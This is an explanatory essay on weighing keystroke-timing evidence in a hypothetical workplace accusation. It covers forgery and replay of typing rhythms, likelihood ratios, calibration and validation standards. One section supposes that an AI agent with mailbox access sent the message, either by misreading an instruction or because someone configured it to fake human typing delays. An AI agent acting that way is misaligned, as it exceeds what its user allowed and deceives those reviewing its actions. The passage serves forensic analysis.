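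A detector trained on one kind of forgery often failed on another, so an expert who reports "no sign of machine typing" should say which kinds the detector was trained and tested on. Lotto and colleagues did not send the forged timings through a real USB device, which could have added telltale delays or hidden existing ones. They also did not measure the detector's false-alarm rate in everyday use, and an AUC doesn't give the error rate at a given threshold.

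Some forgeries are suspicious because they match too well. González's doctoral thesis, *Generalización del modelado de cadencias de tecleo con contextos finitos* (2021), found that very simple forgeries, close to the victim's average timings, got past a detector that had caught more elaborate ones. The detector treated distance from the average as the sign of an impostor, but these forgeries were closer to the average than the genuine user's own typing. Adding examples of these forgeries to the training data fixed the problem. Suppose the bookkeeper's genuine samples lie at distances of 0.6 to 1.1 from her references and the accusation lies at 0.2. A system that only checks whether the distance is below a threshold would report an excellent match, but the examiner should ask why the accusation matches her references so much better than her genuine samples do.

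### What timestamps and sensors add

Some computers have a security chip that could sign the time of each key event as it arrives, which would reveal any later changes to the log. Condrey writes that timestamps signed this way could defeat forged timings. They should work against a program that invents times inside a web page. But if a USB device sends key events at the forged times, the chip will sign them, and the timestamps will be accurate even though no person typed the keys.

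Extra sensors make forgery harder because the forger has more to imitate. A phone, for example, can record how it moves as someone taps the screen, and forged timings don't include that movement. Lotto and colleagues point out that some of these defences need equipment that ordinary keyboards lack.

Liveness detection and signed timestamps don't protect against a colleague who has learned to imitate the bookkeeper's typing rhythm, because the colleague is a live person pressing real keys at the recorded times.

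### Whether the typist composed the words

A check may show that a human typed a message without showing which human. Even a correct match to the bookkeeper would not show that she composed it. Condrey's January study includes 34 sessions in which people copied essays written by a language model. All 34 correctly passed as human, because people had typed them. Their average δ was 0.991, compared with 0.987 for the 13,000 sessions of people writing essays.

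Composing may nevertheless produce a different pattern of pauses from copying. A writer tends to stop before a difficult phrase to work out what to say, whereas a copyist already has the words. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, March 2026) proposes a measure that ranks the parts of a text by complexity, ranks the pauses before them by length, and correlates the two rankings. Condrey gives typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying. These figures come from different datasets, so differences between the people and tasks may explain part of the gap.

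In the main test, on essays by 4,971 student writers, a classifier using seven timing measurements had an AUC of 0.83. This result combines four kinds of imitation, and the classifier must have done worse on the harder kinds, because simple copying and pasting was much easier to detect than the other three. Condrey acknowledges that someone could memorise a text and rehearse the pauses, and that slow typists, people writing in a second language and people with disabilities may produce misleading patterns.

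The paper's account of earlier research needs checking too. Condrey writes that untrained imitators succeeded at least 80% of the time in Tey and colleagues' experiment, but only one of the 84 reached that rate. Condrey also writes that a 2025 study distinguished original writing from copied AI text, but according to the January paper, that study tested only pasted or automatically injected text.

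This method would be of little use for the front-desk message. Condrey calculated its statistical power for documents of more than 1,500 words, and the accusation may be only a few lines long. A copying pattern is also easy to explain innocently, since people often write a difficult message on paper first.

### When a software agent could have sent it

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for a person, can send e-mail from that person's account. If the bookkeeper had given one access to her mailbox, the accusation could have been sent from her account without anyone typing it. The agent might have misinterpreted an instruction, or a colleague might have used her open session to instruct it.

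The key log can rule out some versions of this explanation. An agent that sends a message directly through the mail provider creates no key events at the front desk. One that inserts finished text into the message window leaves a record similar to a paste. If the log contains a press and release for every character, the agent would have had to simulate typing. Most agents don't need to imitate human timing, so even a simple liveness check might detect the simulation. However, somebody could have configured the agent to add realistic delays.

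Sessions that mix human and machine input are harder to interpret. For example, an agent might draft the accusation and a person might then change two sentences. Lotto and colleagues leave such sessions to future research. As with a partly pasted message, the examiner can compare only the characters that the person typed.

The records most likely to settle the matter are:

- the agent's own log of its instructions and actions, from the computer and from the company that runs it
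- the list of applications with access to the mailbox, and the mail provider's record of which one sent the message
- the computer's records of running programs, connected USB devices and remote sessions
- door or camera records showing who was at the desk

A log entry showing that the agent sent the same text at the same time would strongly confirm that the agent produced it. To exclude an agent, an investigator would want complete logs with no such entry, or evidence that no agent had access to the account or the computer. Missing logs are not evidence that no agent was involved. The company may delete its records after a short time, so the investigator should ask for them as soon as the dispute begins.

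Finding that an agent sent the message wouldn't necessarily clear the bookkeeper. She could have told it to.

### When to take a forgery claim seriously

An examiner cannot dismiss a forgery claim by quoting a low false match rate. The examiner should first show that the log is intact and that the key events came from the front-desk keyboard, not from a program, a remote session or another USB device. The examiner should also check that the questioned typing doesn't duplicate an earlier recording or match the bookkeeper's reference samples more closely than her own genuine typing does. Any liveness check should have published error rates from tests on messages of similar length, including forgeries generated from the victim's own typing.

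Whether anyone else had access to her typing data matters as much as these technical checks. If nobody else could have obtained recordings of her typing, replay and forgeries based on her timings are very unlikely, and a colleague would have had little to practise from. Someone could still forge her typing from general statistics, so the examiner would need to test how well the chosen comparison method resists this.

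A forgery claim carries little weight if it rests only on the fact that software can imitate typing, because that is true in every case. The defence should identify a way the forgery could have happened in the case at hand. For example, it might show that a colleague could open the monitoring files, was in the building on the evening the disputed text was typed and had connected an unfamiliar USB device to the computer. Any experiment the defence cites should also involve text of similar length, not short passwords.

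The defence may be unable to produce such evidence because the employer controls the computer. If the employer has wiped the USB records or let the agent's log expire, the lack of any trace of forgery should not count against the bookkeeper.

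## How much a match or non-match should change the odds

Suppose the examiner finds no sign of forgery and reports that the accusation matches the bookkeeper's typing. How much this should strengthen a court's belief that she typed it depends on both the error rates and the number of people who had access to the keyboard. After the same match, the court should be more confident if two people had access than if two hundred did. Suppose here that the computer stands in an unlocked room and that the bookkeeper and 49 colleagues could all have used it that evening.

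### A match among fifty people

With no other evidence, each of the 50 is equally likely to be the typist, so the bookkeeper's chance is 1 in 50, or 2%. The prior odds, meaning the odds before the court considers the typing, are therefore 1 to 49.

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the evidence if the bookkeeper typed the message, divided by its probability if someone else in the relevant population did. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities, gives the odds after the court has considered the evidence:

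posterior odds = prior odds × LR

A likelihood ratio (LR) above 1 supports the claim that both samples came from the same person, and an LR below 1 supports the claim that they came from different people. An LR of 1 supports neither claim, as Longjohn, Smyth and Stern (2022) explain in *Likelihood ratios for categorical count data with applications in digital forensics*.

If the evidence is simply that the system reported a match, the LR follows from the two error rates. The true typist matches unless the system makes a false non-match, and anyone else matches only if it makes a false match:

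LR for a match = (1 − FNMR) / FMR

In the large desktop test, Type2Branch had a false non-match rate of 11.96% at a false match rate of 1%. The likelihood ratio for a match is 0.8804/0.01, or about 88. With prior odds of 1 to 49, the posterior odds are 88 to 49, a probability of 88/(88 + 49), or about 64%.

If an examiner tested one of the 50 people at random in each of 5,000 disputes like this one, the person tested would be the typist in 100 of them. About 88 of those 100 typists would match, but so would 49 of the 4,900 people who did not type the message. About 88 of the 137 matches, or 64%, would therefore be correct.

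The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The first three rows use Type2Branch's desktop results. The last row uses the 25.5% equal error rate that the best method achieved on passwords people typed seven weeks apart.

| FMR | FNMR | LR for a match | Probability after a match | LR for a non-match | Probability after a non-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51% | 9.9 | 17% | 0.006 | 0.01% |
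| 1% | 11.96% | 88 | 64% | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 44.17% | 558 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.9% |
| 25.5% | 25.5% | 2.9 | 5.6% | 0.34 | 0.7% |

The evidence is a "match" in every row, but the probability that the bookkeeper typed the message ranges from under 6% to 92%. In the last row, it is still far more likely that one of the other 49 typed it.

The LR of a match can never exceed 1 divided by the false match rate. At a 1% false match rate, a match from a system that never missed a genuine sample would have an LR of 100, not much higher than 88. To make a match stronger evidence, a developer mostly has to reduce false matches.

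### What a non-match is worth

For a non-match, the LR is the false non-match rate divided by the share of other people whom the system correctly rejects:

LR for a non-match = FNMR / (1 − FMR)

At the 1% threshold, the likelihood ratio for a non-match is 0.1196/0.99, or about 0.12. A non-match is therefore about eight times as probable if someone else typed the message as if the bookkeeper did. It lowers the probability that she typed it from 2% to about 0.2%.

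At the strictest threshold, a non-match has an LR of 0.44, so it divides the odds by only a little more than two. At the loosest threshold, a non-match divides the odds by about 176, more than at any other threshold, but a match multiplies them by only 10. An examiner should choose the threshold before seeing the score.

The non-match in the fifty-person example changes little, since the bookkeeper was already unlikely to be the typist. A non-match matters more when other evidence points to her. If that evidence had put the probability that she was the typist at 90% (odds of 9 to 1), a non-match at the 1% threshold would reduce it to about 52% (odds of 1.1 to 1).

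### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy, which forensic scientists also call transposing the conditional, confuses the probability of a match if the suspect did not type the message with the probability that she did not type it, given a match. In the example, the first probability is 1%, and the second, which is the one the court wants, is 36%. A prosecutor who argued that "the system wrongly matches only 1% of people, so there is a 99% chance that she typed it" would be making this mistake.

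The mistake gets worse as the evidence gets weaker. With both error rates at 25.5%, the same argument would give a 74.5% chance that the bookkeeper typed the message, when the correct figure is under 6%.

A lawyer can misquote an LR that an expert has reported correctly. "The match is 88 times more probable if she typed the message" is correct. "She is 88 times more likely to have typed it than not" would mean odds of 88 to 1, or about 99%, and would be correct only if the prior odds were even. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* discusses whether the confusion matters when LRs are very large, as they often are for DNA. With an LR of a billion, the prior odds would make little difference in most cases, but with an LR of 88 and a pool of 50, they still matter.

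A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by arguing that 1% of a city of 100,000 people is 1,000 people, so the match is worthless. Nearly all of those people were nowhere near the computer. Among the 49 colleagues, the expected number of false matches is about 0.5.

### Who else could have typed it

The prior odds depend on the list of possible typists. With the original five people, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the same match at the 1% threshold raises them to 22 to 1, or a probability of 96%. The typing evidence is no stronger than it was with 50 people, but the probability is higher because the investigator has ruled out the other 45 by other means.

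The list also affects the LR. Longjohn and colleagues recommend using the facts of the case to define the relevant population, because "people in general" is too vague. In voice comparison, it might be speakers of one language with a particular regional accent. For the front desk, it is the people who could have reached the keyboard. A false match rate measured on online volunteers applies to these people only if their typing is about as easy to tell apart from the bookkeeper's as the volunteers' typing was from one another's.

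Lund and Iyer (2017) give the general calculation in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. The denominator of the LR is a weighted average over every alternative:

P(match if someone else typed it) = Σ *wⱼ* × P(match if person *j* typed it)

The weight *wⱼ* is the probability that person *j* was the typist if the bookkeeper was not. Suppose one of the four colleagues types so much like her that he would match 20% of the time, while the other three would each match 0.5%. If all four are equally likely alternatives, the average is 5.4% and the LR is 16. If a known grudge gives the similar colleague a weight of 70% and the others 10% each, the average rises to 14% and the LR falls to 6. The LR can therefore depend on suspicions about other people, which a keystroke examiner has no special ability to judge.

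The same formula can account for forgery. In the example of the 50 people, we can assume that if the bookkeeper did not type the message, there is a 2% chance that someone forged her typing rhythm. We can also assume that such a forgery would match 90% of the time at either of the two stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | LR without forgery | LR with a 2% chance of forgery | Probability after a match |
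|---|---|---|---|
| 1% FMR | 88 | 32 | 39% |
| 0.1% FMR | 558 | 29 | 38% |

The stricter threshold no longer helps, because if she didn't type the text, a match is now more likely to come from deliberate imitation than from coincidence. The 2% is invented, and it could be far lower in a case where nobody else had access to her typing. But an expert who reports an LR of 558 is implicitly assuming that the chance of successful forgery is well below 1 in 1,000.

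### Searching a thousand employees

Suppose the company has no suspect and compares the accusation with typing from all 1,000 employees, one of whom typed it. At a 1% false match rate, about ten innocent employees will match, and the typist has an 88% chance of matching. If all employees are equally likely beforehand to be the typist, the prior odds for each are 1 to 999, and a match raises the probability that an employee typed the accusation to only about 8%.

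At the 0.1% threshold, the search should produce about one false match, but it has only a 56% chance of finding the typist. The probability that any given match is the typist is therefore about 36%.

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives a more extreme example. If 100,000 guns are equally likely to have fired a bullet before the comparison, even a match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves odds of only about 1 to 10 that the matching gun fired it.

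A search provides extra information if the investigator reports all of its results. In the earlier example of 50 people, if the examiner tests everyone at the 1% threshold and only the bookkeeper matches, a particular colleague can be the typist only if the system both wrongly matched her and missed him. The full set of results is therefore about 729 times as probable if she typed the message as if he did. Dividing by the 49 colleagues gives odds of about 15 to 1 that she typed it, a probability of 94%, compared with 64% from her match alone.

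That calculation assumes that the typist is among the 50 and that the errors are independent. But all 50 comparisons use the same questioned sample. A sample with a common rhythm may match many people at once, while an unusual one may match only the typist. The figure of ten false matches is an average over many searches, and a single search could easily produce three or thirty.

If an investigator suspects someone because a search produced a match, that match cannot be counted again as evidence supporting the suspicion. Further evidence has to come from another source, such as door records.

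### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Reporting only "match" discards information. A score just above the threshold and one far above it get the same LR, although the second is usually better evidence. A score-based LR uses the score itself. *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023) describes the method plainly. The examiner plots one curve of the scores from known same-source pairs and another of the scores from known different-source pairs, then divides the height of the first curve by the height of the second at the score in the case:

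LR = (density of same-person scores at *s*) / (density of different-person scores at *s*)

The choice of threshold can determine whether the bookkeeper's original score of 66 raises or lowers the odds. With the error rates from the invented test of ten same-person and ten different-person comparisons, the score is a match at a threshold of 60, with an LR of 0.8/0.2, or 4. At a threshold of 70, it is a non-match with an LR of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

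To calculate an LR from the score itself, the examiner compares how common scores near 66 are in each group. Between 60 and 75, there are three same-person scores (63, 69 and 74) and two different-person scores (64 and 71), so the LR is about 1.5. Within five points of 66, there are two of each, so the LR is 1. On this evidence, a score of 66 should barely change the odds on who typed the message.

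The difference between 1.5 and 1 comes from having so few scores. With more data, examiners often use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at each observed score and averages the bumps into a curve. Someone still has to choose the width of the bumps, and Galbraith notes in a 2017 presentation, *Analyzing User-Event Data Using Score-based Likelihood Ratios with Marked Point Processes*, that the width matters far more than the shape. Choosing the width is a particular problem for very high scores, because a test may contain almost no different-person pairs in that range and a small change in the curve can multiply the LR.

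Reducing the evidence to one score also loses information, even if the curves are accurate. In *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data* (2020), Galbraith compared locations from Twitter accounts in consecutive months. In Orange County, LRs calculated directly from the locations separated same-account from different-account pairs with an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.783 for LRs based on a distance score. The score-based LRs correctly pointed to the same account for more of the same-account pairs (61% versus 38%), but also wrongly did so for more of the different-account pairs (16% versus 4%).

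### Why similarity is not enough

Two typing samples can be alike because one person produced both, or because many people type that way. Morrison and Enzinger (2018) argue in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* that a likelihood ratio must account for both similarity and typicality (how common the questioned sample's features are in the relevant population).

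They demonstrated this by simulation, so that they knew the correct likelihood ratios (LRs). Their simulated measurement varied twice as much between sources as within one source. In a typing equivalent, suppose people's average hold times have a mean of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20, and each person's hold times vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 10. Individual hold times across the population then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22. If all these values are normally distributed, the LR for a single questioned hold time is the height of the bookkeeper's curve at that value divided by the height of the population's curve at the same value.

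| Bookkeeper's average hold | Questioned hold | Difference | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 0 | 2.2 |
| 120 ms | 120 ms | 0 | 3.3 |
| 140 ms | 140 ms | 0 | 11 |

The first two rows correspond to the two sources that Morrison and Enzinger simulated, and the third extends their example. The hold time in the questioned message equals her average in every row, so a similarity score would be the same each time. But a hold of 140 milliseconds is rare in this population, so a match at that value is less likely if someone else typed the message.

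A hold time slightly off the suspect's average can be stronger evidence than an exact match. If the bookkeeper's average is 120 milliseconds, a questioned hold of 125 has an LR of 3.7, compared with 3.3 for a hold of exactly 120. The longer hold is slightly less probable for her, but its probability falls by a larger proportion for the rest of the population.

Morrison and Enzinger tested several kinds of score on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 300 sources. They concluded that if a score measures only similarity, converting it to an LR cannot restore the missing typicality. This is a serious problem for keystroke systems. Morrison and Enzinger name the Manhattan distance as a similarity-only score, and the distance between two TypeNet embeddings also measures similarity. Type2Branch receives information about how other people would type the same keys, which may help it place unusual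 samples, but its final score is still a distance between samples.

The LR of 88 has the same weakness, since Morrison and Enzinger treat "match" and "non-match" as a similarity score with only two values. The 88 is an average over people with common and uncommon rhythms, so it may overstate the strength of the evidence if the accusation was typed in a rhythm that is common in the office, and understate it if the rhythm is rare.

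One remedy is to include typicality in the score, for example by measuring how much better each interval fits the bookkeeper's profile than the population's. This requires data from the right population. Morrison and Enzinger cite earlier work in which performance was much worse when the data for judging typicality came from a different population. For the front desk, timings from online volunteers might make a rhythm look rare even if half the office types that way.

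*Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (2025) goes further and argues that examiners should not use methods that ignore typicality. It considers two alternatives. A specific-source method models the suspect's own typing in detail, which requires more relevant data than examiners usually have. A common-source method assesses whether two samples came from the same member of the population or from two different members, so examiners can use data from many people to estimate how much a person's typing usually varies. The paper generally recommends the common-source method. It also shows that converting measurements to percentile ranks before comparing them does not make up for ignoring typicality.

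### Calibration and its cost

A system can rank samples well but still report LRs that are far too large or too small. Calibration adjusts the system's output so that its LRs match how often it is right. In a large test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, nine out of ten pairs with an LR of 9 should be from the same person. If only six out of ten are, the LR should have been 1.5.

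One way to calibrate scores is the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which Morrison and Enzinger used in their simulation. It sorts the test scores and merges neighbouring ones wherever the LR would otherwise fall as similarity rises. With the invented scores from the front-desk example, it merges those from 56 to 71 into one group, three from same-person pairs and three from different-person pairs, so a score of 66 gets an LR of 1. All six scores above 71 came from same-person pairs, so the algorithm gives them an infinite LR, which would amount to certainty. No court should accept that on the basis of 20 comparisons.

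The usual measure of how good a system's LRs are is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A perfect system has a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) of 0, and one that always reports a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Cllr penalizes misleading results more heavily the stronger they are. If two samples come from different people, the penalty is 1.6 for an LR of 2 and 6.7 for an LR of 100.

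Suppose an expert relies on Type2Branch's results at the 1% threshold and reports an LR of 88 for every match and 0.12 for every non-match. Under the conditions of that test, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) is 0.31. If both error rates are really 25.5% in the expert's cases, the same LRs give a Cllr of 1.30. An expert who always said that the typing was neutral would score 1, so the court would be better off with that expert. The correct LRs of 2.9 and 0.34 would bring the Cllr down to 0.82.

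Van Lierop and colleagues divide the cost into these two parts. Poor discrimination accounts for 0.82: the system can't separate people well under those conditions, and recalibration can't fix that. The remaining 0.48 is due to poor calibration, which an examiner could remove with data from the right conditions.

The measure gives the same weight to evidence that wrongly implicates someone as to evidence that wrongly clears them, which a criminal court may not want. It also does not show whether the LRs are too high or too low. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems and found no clear standard for a good value. Values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for voice comparison and from 0.12 to 1.66 for faces, partly because the studies used different data. A keystroke expert who reports a value of 0.31 therefore needs to explain what typing data produced it.

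### The closest forensic studies

No published study appears to have calculated LRs from key timings and tested how well they are calibrated. The forensic work that Shadman and colleagues describe is about identifying typists. For example, Mondal and Bours compared candidates in pairs to determine which student had typed a sample from an online exam. The LRs of 88 and 558 are calculated from published error rates, and nobody has tested them as measures of evidential weight in cases like the front-desk dispute.

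In the nearest tested work, *Analyzing user-event data using score-based likelihood ratios with marked point processes*, Galbraith and Smyth (2017) studied logs of a week of computer activity from 28 students. They divided each student's web browsing into visits to Facebook and visits to other sites, then tested whether the times of the visits alone could show that both sets came from the same student.

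One of Galbraith and Smyth's scores, the coefficient of segregation, measures whether visits tend to be closest in time to other visits of the same kind. The two kinds are more likely to be mixed together if one person made both, because that person opens Facebook between visits to other sites. For each pair of logs, Galbraith and Smyth estimated the score curves from everyone except the people being compared. According to Galbraith's presentation, the LR was above 1 for 26 of the 28 same-person pairs and below 1 for 744 of the 756 different-person pairs. Galbraith (2017) reported in *Statistical Analysis of User-Event Data in a Digital Forensics Context* that, with 55 students, the LR was above 1 for 52 of 55 same-person pairs and below 1 for 2,906 of 2,970 different-person pairs.

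These counts treat an LR of 1.1 and an LR of 1,000 as equally correct, so they provide little evidence about calibration. Galbraith also warns that the results may not generalise beyond this data set. Unlike typing rhythm, the signal depends on two streams of activity happening at the same times, so it could not link the accusation to reference samples from another week.

Longjohn, Smyth and Stern compared how often people did different things, such as opening particular apps. Their model treats each event as independent of the one before, which is a strong assumption, and they write that it needs more work before anyone can use it in practice. The same assumption would be risky for keystrokes, because a person who is typing slowly is probably still typing slowly a second later.

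Longjohn and Smyth (2024) studied a question closer to the open session in *Likelihood ratios for changepoints in categorical event data*. They asked whether one person generated all the activity on an account or device, or whether a second person took over partway through. Earlier methods required the examiner to specify when the change happened. If the examiner put it at six o'clock but the bookkeeper left at half past six, half an hour of her own activity would count as the second user's. The new method allows for uncertainty about the time. In simulated takeovers using real activity logs, it performed about as well as a method given the exact time, and considerably better than one given the wrong time. An examiner could apply the same idea to a long keystroke log, but the study used event categories, not key timings.

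### Whose likelihood ratio should the court use?

Lund and Iyer, who are statisticians at NIST, object to the idea that an expert can supply an LR for somebody else to put into Bayes' rule. In their 2017 paper they contrast two equations:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's LR

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's LR

They argue that only the first follows from Bayesian reasoning, because an LR depends on personal judgements about which alternatives to consider, how likely each one is and which statistical model to use. For example, a juror who knows about the similar colleague with the grudge should have a lower LR than an expert who does not.

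They accept that experts may report LRs, but want them to show how much the figure depends on their assumptions. They propose an "uncertainty pyramid", in which the expert calculates the range of LRs that reasonable models give under strict assumptions, then repeats the calculation under progressively looser ones. For keystrokes the range could be very wide. The match had an LR of 88 at the 1% threshold if the large desktop test was a fair model of the case, but only 2.9 if the errors were more like those for passwords after seven weeks.

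In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) replied that Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice that does not exist. They wrote that everyone agrees a decision maker should not accept an expert's LR without further consideration, and that courts often examine the basis for such figures. They maintained that the LR is the most informative summary of the evidence and that experts should present it and explain how they constructed it. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) also criticised Lund and Iyer's claim in a commentary on their paper. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* summarises a mathematical argument for the LR by the statistician I. J. Good. He argued that if the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each of the two claims, that value must be the LR or a function of it.

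Good's argument supports using an LR but doesn't show whose LR to use. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer answered their critics by collecting passages that seem to recommend the second equation. In one from 1992, Robertson and Vignaux suggest that an expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also signed the 2018 reply, which makes it harder to accept that nobody advocated the practice.

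Lund and Iyer suggest that jurors treat the expert's opinion as a new piece of evidence and ask how likely the expert would be to give it under each claim. Suppose an expert reports an LR of 558, but in realistic blind tests the same laboratory reported an LR at least that high for 50% of same-person pairs and 2% of different-person pairs. A juror who knew only this could reasonably use an LR of 25. Among the 50 possible typists, the probability that the bookkeeper was the typist would then be 34%, compared with 92% for a juror who accepted the expert's figure.

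Both sides want the court to see the basis for an LR, but they disagree more about what an expert should do when there is little data. Gittelson and colleagues say experts should not limit LRs to cases with adequate empirical information, while Lund and Iyer emphasise data on how the whole method performs. Lund and Iyer have the better argument for keystroke evidence, because without tests on similar typing neither the expert nor the juror has a good way to tell an LR of 3 from one of 88.

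### Multiplying in other evidence

If two pieces of evidence are independent, a court can multiply their LRs. They are independent if learning one would not change how likely the other is, both when we assume the bookkeeper typed the message and when we assume the bookkeeper did not. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* uses the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, which adds the logarithms of the LRs instead of multiplying the LRs.

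Suppose a cleaner reports seeing the bookkeeper at the desk while someone was typing the message. The cleaner would probably report seeing her half the time if she was there, and would mistake someone else for her 10% of the time, so the report has an LR of 5. Such a mistake has nothing to do with typing rhythm, so this LR can be multiplied by the LR of 88 for a match at the 1% threshold. The combined LR is 440, which raises the bookkeeper's probability from 64% with the match alone to 90%.

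The LR of 5 applies to the cleaner's report, not to the bookkeeper's actual presence. If the cleaner made the report only after hearing about the keystroke match, the report and the match are no longer independent, and the report might add almost nothing.

Results from two programs run on the same recording are not independent either, so their LRs should not simply be multiplied. If both report a match, each with an LR of 88, multiplying gives about 7,750. But if the programs always agree, the second match adds nothing and the LR is still 88. In practice they would sometimes disagree, and the correct LR would lie between these figures. Finding it requires testing the programs together. The same applies to separate scores for hold times and flight times.

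Multiplying the LRs for two messages from the same evening can also overstate the evidence. Suppose the 1% false match rate comes entirely from one innocent person in ten, who matches the bookkeeper 10% of the time. If the first message matches falsely, its typist must be one of those people, so the second has a 10% chance of matching too. The chance of two false matches is therefore 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying 1% by 1%. If the bookkeeper's own two messages would match independently, the combined LR is about 775, a tenth of what multiplication suggests.

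Deliberate imitation links the pieces of evidence more strongly. A colleague who wanted to frame the bookkeeper might use her account, copy her usual greeting and replay her typing rhythm. These would look like three independent pieces of evidence against her, even though they all came from one plan.

The court must also avoid counting evidence twice. If door records reduced the list of possible typists from 50 people to five, they have already changed the prior odds from 1:49 to 1:4. Multiplying those odds by an LR for the same records would count them again.

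## What validation is needed before the method is relied on

The likelihood ratio of 88 for a match came from a test in which online volunteers copied sentences. Anyone who uses it against the bookkeeper assumes that the same error rates hold for a message typed at the front desk. Validation means checking such assumptions on samples whose typists are known.

An examiner who wants to rely on keystroke evidence has three questions to answer:

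1. Can keystroke comparison tell people apart in general?
2. Can this version of the software do it?
3. Can it do it under the conditions of this case?

A yes to one question does not settle the next. Type2Branch's competition results support a yes to the first, at least for copied sentences typed minutes apart. A laboratory that retrains the network on other data has a different system, which the competition did not test. If the laboratory tests its own version only on more copied sentences, it still won't know how well that version handles a three-line accusation and reference samples collected seven weeks later.

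### What the standards require

The fullest statement of what a forensic method needs comes from PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president, in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It separates foundational validity, which means that a method can be reliable in principle, from validity as applied, which means that an examiner has applied it reliably in practice. Foundational validity requires a consistent procedure and measured error rates. The studies that measure those rates should meet six criteria:

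- The samples resemble real evidence in quality, come from populations relevant to real cases and are numerous enough to estimate the error rates.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
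- Separate groups reach similar conclusions in more than one study.

PCAST applied these criteria strictly and found that firearms analysis fell short because only one study was appropriately designed, although that study estimated a false match rate of about 1 in 66. It also did not accept experience as a substitute for testing, because examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million, reasoning that the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications, but this assumed that every mistake had been discovered.

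Validity as applied requires examiners to show through testing that they can use the method, to report its error rates and to show that the study samples are relevant to the case. PCAST also writes that the false match rate should "certainly" be below 5%. A keystroke laboratory can meet that limit by tightening the threshold, but it will then miss more genuine matches. With passwords typed up to seven weeks apart, a 1% false match rate meant missing 80% to 95% of genuine samples. If 95% are missed, a match has a likelihood ratio of only 5. PCAST advises suspicion of tests that rarely detect a true match, because false matches may be nearly as common as correct ones.

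The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of samples. A scenario evaluation tests a whole system in a simulated application, and an operational evaluation tests it in a particular setting with the people who use it there. The large keystroke competition was a technology evaluation. It used existing recordings, so it could not have revealed a fault in a recorder like the one at the front desk. The standard also excludes deliberate attempts to subvert a system, so a laboratory can comply fully without running any forgery trials.

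Voice comparison is the closest model for typing, because a person's voice also varies from day to day and with the recording equipment. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, recommend that one recording in each test pair should reflect the conditions of the questioned recording and the other those of the reference recording. Nobody whose voice was used to train or calibrate the system should appear in the validation test. A laboratory can validate in advance for conditions it expects to meet, or run a new validation for a particular case. If it lacks suitable data for either, it should not make the comparison.

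The only pass mark that Morrison and colleagues accept for voice comparison is a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) below 1, the value for a system that always reports an LR of 1. They argue that rejecting a system because its LRs are weak would be a fallacy, since several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. A system with both error rates at 25.5%, like the best one for passwords after seven weeks, would have a Cllr of 0.82 if it reported the correct LRs, so it would meet this standard but fail PCAST's 5% limit.

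The difference reflects a concern about how jurors will interpret a reported match. PCAST cites an online experiment in which mock jurors guessed that examiners wrongly match handwriting about once in 100,000 comparisons. A juror with that expectation would badly overrate a "match" from the password system. The voice-comparison rule is more logical if the expert reports the likelihood ratio of 2.9 and explains how weak it is, but the 5% limit is safer if the expert reports only a "match".

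Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, notes that the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales has also stressed validation under casework conditions. ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, covers the process from collecting evidence to reporting on it. A keystroke laboratory would need such a standard as well as the biometric one, which covers only performance testing.

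### The objection that error rates are not enough

Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017) argue in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* that PCAST is wrong to measure the weight of evidence by error rates. They consider it clumsy to declare a match and then work out its value, because a likelihood ratio can do both in one step. The front-desk score of 66, for example, counted for or against the bookkeeper depending on the threshold.

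Evett and colleagues also defend the use of judgement. In their example, investigators find material on a suspect's clothing, and the scientist needs to know how often such material turns up on innocent people. The ideal survey would cover similar people in the same area at about the same time. The only available survey is older, comes from somewhere else and covers a slightly different group, so someone has to judge whether it is relevant. They add that software does not remove such judgements, because its developers build their own into the code.

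Several forensic organisations had suggested that experience, training and professional standards could establish validity without tests. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had named an alternative to testing that would. That reply does not answer the later criticism from Evett and colleagues, who are not against testing. They say they could support calibrating experts' judgements, which requires cases with known answers.

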